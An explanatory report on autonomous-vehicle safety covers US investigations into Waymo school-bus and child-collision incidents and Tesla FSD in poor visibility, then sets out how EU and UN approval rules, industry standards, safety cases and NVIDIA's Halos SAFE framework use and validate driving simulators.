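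On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, though Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query was still open in early December, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report. The NTSB has not published a probable cause. It expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

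The fix may have made a difference even though most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled. More than half of the incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if incidents per mile had dropped sharply. The total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The later incidents do prove that the problem as a whole was not solved.

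### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off time, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) states that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports a slightly different preliminary account from the NTSB, in which she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed in front of it.

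Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using its own model of human reactions, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes both claims from the company's statement.

Even if both are correct, they do not answer NHTSA's question, which is whether the car was cautious enough for a street full of children. The comparison gives the human driver the same starting speed. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered, so the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in the same distance is

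$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}$$

A car travelling at 15 mph that began braking at the same point, and equally hard, would have stopped before reaching the child. This calculation is rough, because a slower car would also have arrived later, when the child was somewhere else. But it shows how much the outcome can depend on a small difference in speed before anyone comes into view.

The documents do not identify a faulty component. If Waymo's account is right, detection worked, and any fault lies in the choice of speed. Waymo also says its cars regularly meet pedestrians who appear from behind parked vehicles, so this type of scenario was not new. This run would have passed a simulated test that counts only collisions a reference driver could have avoided. According to the same early-December report, NHTSA's investigation was still open, and the NTSB's was continuing when it published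 its preliminary findings in March.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras, and a separate function, degradation detection, is meant to identify when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after a Tesla using it killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall, covering 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. According to the findings quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In some crashes it also lost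 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla updated its degradation detection after the pedestrian's death, but the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The analysis was still the latest stage on 20 October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it.

Missed vehicles and late warnings suggest that perception was at fault, and perception from camera images is normally a learned component. But NHTSA has not yet determined the cause, and the quoted findings do not describe how Tesla tested the system in poor visibility.

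Such a test could include the fog and glare filters described earlier, but it would need to check more than lane keeping, because a car can stay centred in its lane in fog while driving towards a vehicle it hasn't detected. The tester would also need to check when the warning comes, since a driver who needs three seconds to look up and take over travels 60 m in that time at 72 km/h.

### From a road failure to a new test

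One confirmed incident proves that a failure can happen, but a list of incidents is a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, so the district can document cases that would go unnoticed elsewhere. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have caused under-reporting. Even a complete count would need a denominator, such as the number of times Waymos met a stopped school bus or Teslas drove into fog.

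A failure that led to an incident on the road might still have been found in simulation. To check, the developer can rebuild the event in the simulator and run the software version that failed. If it fails again, the simulator was good enough, and either the scenario or the right test oracle was missing. If it passes, the simulator lacks something that mattered, such as glare on a lens or a wrong answer from a remote assistant. None of the official documents on these cases reports such a test.

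The same reconstruction is the first step in turning the failure into a permanent test. For the bus incidents of autumn 2025, the developer would use the recorded positions of the vehicles and the state of the bus's lights to confirm that the August release drives off too early in simulation. Without that check, a pass by the corrected software would not show that the fix worked. The test would have to run until the bus retracts its stop arm. The developer would then vary the number of lanes, the traffic behind and the length of the wait. For the January case, the variations would include wrong and delayed answers from the assistant.

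Some of this requires new recordings. In December 2025, Waymo met with Austin's school district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). A developer that retrains a network on such recordings should keep some buses and streets out of the training data. Otherwise the network may pass its tests by recognizing familiar examples, as some models in Fail2Drive seem to have done.

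A company can narrow the operational design domain while it develops a fix. A recall notice from NHTSA (2026) records that after Waymo cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while the software remedy was still in development. Waymo also stopped using freeways after cars entered closed construction zones. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways nine days later, according to NHTSA's (2026) recall report. Albeu reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November after cars entered closed sections, but cites no official document.

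Nine days is too short to confirm a fix by mileage. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations in seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. To be 95% confident that a fix had cut that rate by at least 90%, Waymo would need about 35 million miles without a citation, or nearly nine weeks of driving at four million miles a week, all while schools were open. A company therefore has to rely mostly on simulated and closed-track tests when deciding whether to release a fix. The August release handled school buses worse than an earlier version had, so the developer also has to rerun the tests from old failures on every new release, including those unrelated to buses.

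## What approval rules and safety cases require of simulation

In Europe, a developer can use simulated tests to help get an automated vehicle approved, but it must first show that the simulator is good enough for that use. Regulators call this credibility assessment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires it for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that serve a fixed area or route. The European Commission amended the regulation in 2026, but the requirements below come from the original text.

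UN rules contain similar requirements. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) developed an assessment method that combines simulation with track tests, road tests and an audit of the manufacturer. The method's credibility framework, as reproduced by Siemens, covers both the models and how the manufacturer manages them. The UN regulation on driver assistance (published on EUR-Lex) also has an annex on simulation credibility.

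### Credibility assessment for a motorway bend

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval under UN Regulation 157 for a car that keeps its lane on motorways, and wants to use simulated runs as evidence for bends the car hasn't driven. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) explains that the manufacturer has to show that simulated and physical results correlate within the specific area of use. The EU regulation leaves Regulation 157 systems to the UN rules, but the steps it describes fit this example well.

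The manufacturer first states the simulator's purpose, assumptions and known limitations. Here the purpose could be to predict the largest cross-track error on bends with a radius of at least 250 m, at up to 110 km/h, on dry asphalt with clear markings. If the assessment succeeds, the simulator's results count only within these limits. The assessment has to be more thorough when a wrong result could cause more harm or when the approval relies more on the simulator's results.

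The next step is verification, which checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly. For example, the manufacturer could cut the simulator's time step from 10 to 5 milliseconds. If the largest error on a bend changes from 0.30 to 0.31 m, the numerical error is small, but if it changes to 0.45 m, the result depends on the time step and is not yet usable. Verification also includes a sensitivity analysis, in which the manufacturer varies inputs such as tyre grip and steering delay to find which matter most. If an extra 50 milliseconds of delay adds 10 cm to the error and a heavier load adds 1 cm, the manufacturer has to measure the delay carefully.

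Models with random elements must be able to repeat a run exactly. A simulator whose results change whenever the computer is busy would not meet this requirement.

The manufacturer also has to compare the simulator with physical tests, because a simulator can pass all these checks and still mispredict how the real car behaves. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios and the quantities to compare. The regulation sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and physical results, so the manufacturer also sets that limit and has to justify it for the purpose of the test.

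Suppose the simulator predicts a largest cross-track error of 0.30 m on one bend, and five track runs give 0.36, 0.41, 0.33, 0.38 and 0.37 m. The real error is 0.07 m larger on average, and the five differences have a standard deviation of 0.029 m. With 95% confidence, the difference in one further run on that bend will be below

$$0.07 + 2.13 \times 0.029 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.14 \text{ m}$$

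where 2.13 is the statistical factor for five runs. The regulation requires safety margins where the simulator's results are uncertain. In the lane that Ghalan and colleagues used, the car has 0.668 m of room on each side, so the manufacturer should accept simulated runs only up to about 0.53 m. A run with an error of 0.60 m would fail, although the simulated car stayed in its lane.

Even this margin may be too small if the manufacturer wants to make a claim about thousands of runs, because one further run in twenty could exceed it. The calculation also relies on the difference on one bend being typical of other bends, and the manufacturer would have to check this on several of them.

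Under the regulation, manufacturers should distinguish between uncertainty that they can only estimate, such as variation caused by gusts of wind, and uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, such as not having measured the grip of the asphalt. More measurements reduce only the second kind.

### What the assessor checks

The manufacturer collects this evidence in a "simulation handbook", stores every simulator version that produced approval data, and documents the training of the people who ran the simulator. The approval authority must assess the documents and may also run physical tests.

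This leaves the manufacturer free to validate the complete simulator or parts of it, such as the vehicle or sensor models. But as the robot-car experiments showed, a simulator with accurate motion can still give false alarms because of its images.

The regulation also says the validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. No set of comparisons can prove this. A simulator that matches the car on bends with radii of 300 m and 500 m will probably match it on a 400 m bend, but there is much less reason to expect a match on a wet road at night.

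Approval still involves physical tests alongside simulation. The EU lane-keeping test lasts at least five minutes and includes a lead vehicle that swerves in its lane and another vehicle driving close beside the car. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year whether performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. These reports can expose errors in the simulator, but only after the vehicles are in service.

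### A comparison at Volvo Cars

Fei and colleagues at Volvo Cars compared their simulator with a real car in scenarios based on Regulation 157. They ran the same version of the driving system in both and repeated each scenario five times on a test track. In one scenario, a car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary vehicle. The test was run at 55 km/h on a bend with a 140 m radius, and the automated car had to brake while staying in the centre of a 3.5 m lane.

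The track runs did not start from exactly the same positions, so the team aligned them by the distance to the other vehicle. They then set the simulated car's speed to the average from the track runs and adjusted its sensor range to match the distance at which the real car had detected the target.

These adjustments make it easier to compare how the two cars plan and brake after detection. But the comparison can no longer show whether the simulator predicts the detection distance correctly, because the team took that distance from the track test. The simulated sensors were also ideal, reporting every object in range that was not hidden behind another.

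This design is reasonable for the simulator's stated purpose of evaluating planning and control. A manufacturer couldn't use the same comparison to support a claim about a camera network that detects lane lines. Fei and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

### UN, US and Chinese rules

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The final changes to the draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), show that it will be UN Regulation 185. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

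The regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft adopted earlier in the year also required the driving system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

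The date the regulation takes effect is less clear. In July, electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month later. That seems too early, because the agreement behind UN regulations normally gives member countries six months to object.

At the same session, the forum also adopted a global technical regulation. It requires virtual, track and road tests, a safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries that apply UN Regulation 185 can recognize each other's approvals, whereas a global technical regulation takes legal effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own rules.

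Regulators have not settled how strict credibility assessment should be. At a UN workshop in May 2026 on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, most participants wanted to start from the text for automated driving. They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). Until then, two authorities could reasonably demand different margins for the same simulator.

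In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The government does not approve vehicles before sale, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall, as it did with Waymo. A US developer can therefore rely on a simulator that no regulator has assessed.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would include independent assessments of companies' safety processes. NHTSA leads the US delegation to the UN forum, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). However, the global regulation would bind US manufacturers only if NHTSA adopted it through its own rulemaking.

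China requires government approval before a car model goes on sale. In November 2023, it opened a pilot programme that lets manufacturers seek approval for cars with Level 3 and Level 4 systems and use them in limited areas. China also helped lead the work on the global technical regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

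### Four standards and a wet road

Approval rules leave much of the technical method to industry standards. Four of these standards cover different issues for a car that has to keep its lane in rain.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera can work as designed while the network classifies a bright reflection in a wet rut as a lane line. The standard requires developers to look for such conditions, including ones they don't know about, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not require them to list every unknown condition.

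ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, including trained ones. Developers following it define what the network has to achieve and assess whether the training and test data are adequate for that. For the wet road, a developer would need to show that the data contain enough rain of the right kinds, and that the test recordings are separate from the training recordings.

ISO 34502 provides a method for choosing scenarios based on disturbances to perception, traffic and vehicle control. It focuses on events that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent driver could prevent. Rain can disturb perception and control at the same time, because it hides road markings and reduces grip. Separate tests of a wet lens and a slippery road could miss a failure that occurs only when both are present.

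UL 4600 requires a complete safety case and lists topics and common mistakes that the developer must consider. It does not prescribe particular tests or a minimum number of miles, so an assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports the claims. A weak argument can look complete because it has an entry under every heading.

### A safety case for lane keeping in rain

A short safety case could run as follows:

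- **Claim:** on motorways, at up to 110 km/h and in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, the car leaves its lane in fewer than 1 in 5,000 one-minute runs.
- **Evidence from simulation:** the car completed 20,000 simulated runs in rain without leaving its lane.
- **Evidence about the simulator:** its cross-track errors closely matched those from 100 runs on a dry track.
- **Assumption:** the simulator is also valid for rain.

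With no failures in 20,000 independent runs, the failure rate in the simulator is below about 1 in 6,700 at 95% confidence. But the claim is about real roads, and the only comparison with a real car was made in dry conditions. The argument therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the simulator's results also hold on real roads in other conditions, which is the only step with no evidence to support it.

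What could go wrong depends on how the simulator represents rain. With ideal sensors like those in the Volvo study, rain could make the road slippery but could not hide a lane marking, so all 20,000 runs would in effect test the camera network in dry weather. A simulator that draws rain in the camera images avoids this problem, but the network may respond differently to real rain, however similar the two look. If reflections cause errors in the real car and the simulator doesn't draw them, more simulated runs will not reveal those errors.

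The developer could add 100 physical runs on a wet track. Even if the car kept its lane every time, the real failure rate could still be as high as 3%, which is 150 times the claimed limit. The wet runs are more useful for checking the simulator, because each one measures the cross-track error as well as whether the car passed. If the simulated and real errors agree within a small margin in both light and heavy rain, the assumption becomes more credible. A few dozen runs can be enough to reveal a difference.

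Track sprinklers do not reproduce the spray behind a lorry or the glare of headlights on a wet road at dusk. Recordings from real rain can cover some of these conditions. The developer would also have to repeat the comparison after retraining the network, because the new version may respond to details in the simulated images that did not affect the old one.

If the developer can't support the assumption, it can remove rain from the operational design domain. The safety case must then claim that the car detects rain early enough to hand over control or stop safely, and this new claim needs its own evidence from real rain. NHTSA's investigation of late visibility warnings in Teslas shows that timely detection can't be assumed.

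### NVIDIA's Halos SAFE

Halos SAFE, which NVIDIA presented in Berlin in autumn 2026, is a set of tools and procedures for producing this kind of evidence. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes it as a safety evaluation framework that tests scenarios in simulation and assesses the results against safety requirements. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, a longer company document by Topan, Anand and colleagues, appears to describe the same framework under the name Halos SEF.

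The process starts with a measurable requirement. For example, a driver-assistance system that turns across traffic at intersections must cause no more than one serious conflict every 20,000 hours. To show this at 95% confidence, a developer needs about 60,000 hours without such a conflict. Those hours also have to match how customers drive, so 60,000 hours of mostly motorway driving would not be enough.

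The developer then selects the relevant intersections from the recordings and runs them in simulation. Topan and colleagues recommend different tests for different claims. Replaying recorded sensor data is enough to find needless emergency braking, because the false trigger is the failure being tested for. Testing collision avoidance at intersections requires a closed loop and realistic images.

NVIDIA checks its simulator by rerunning a real drive in simulation with the same software, vehicle build and sensor inputs. Any difference in the result measures the reality gap for that drive. The company says developers should repeat this check throughout a project and include the gap in the safety argument. But the check covers only situations the car has driven, so it provides little evidence about a modified version of the drive in which another car arrives a second earlier or the automated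 car takes a different path.

Software then searches the simulated runs for failures, and people review the events it flags. The reviewers don't see the failures it misses, so the developer has to measure what share it catches. If it catches 90%, then 60,000 hours without a flagged failure only support a claim of at most one failure per 18,000 hours. Topan and colleagues say that the safety argument must include both these misses and errors in automatic labels.

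They also warn that an acceptable average can hide failures concentrated in particular conditions. In the intersection example, if 5% of driving takes place in rain and all the serious conflicts happen then, an overall rate of one conflict in 20,000 hours would mean one in 1,000 hours of driving in rain.

They give a shortage of rain data as an example of a gap that an evaluation might find. They suggest collecting more recordings in rain, searching existing recordings for it, or generating it with a tool called Cosmos Transfer. Generated rain is the cheapest to produce in quantity, but the developer has to show that the driving network responds to it as it would to real rain. That requires real recordings of rain, which the developer is short of. A modest number might be enough to validate the tool if they cover the kinds of rain it will generate.

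The framework organizes its evidence about simulators much as the EU rules do, starting with the intended use, moving through verification and comparison with the physical world, and ending with a judgement of suitability. Topan and colleagues refer to the new UN regulation for this structure. Their document explains how to measure a reality gap but reports no measured gaps or failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge from it how well the process works. NVIDIA also sells some of the tools that the document recommends.

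Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* notes that Halos SAFE is not a certification and does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe. NVIDIA runs a separate inspection laboratory, which issues reports and certificates to support certification by others. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has assessed the safety planning and test strategy for NVIDIA's Level 4 system against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. That assessment covered NVIDIA's plan for demonstrating safety, and NVIDIA still has to produce the results.
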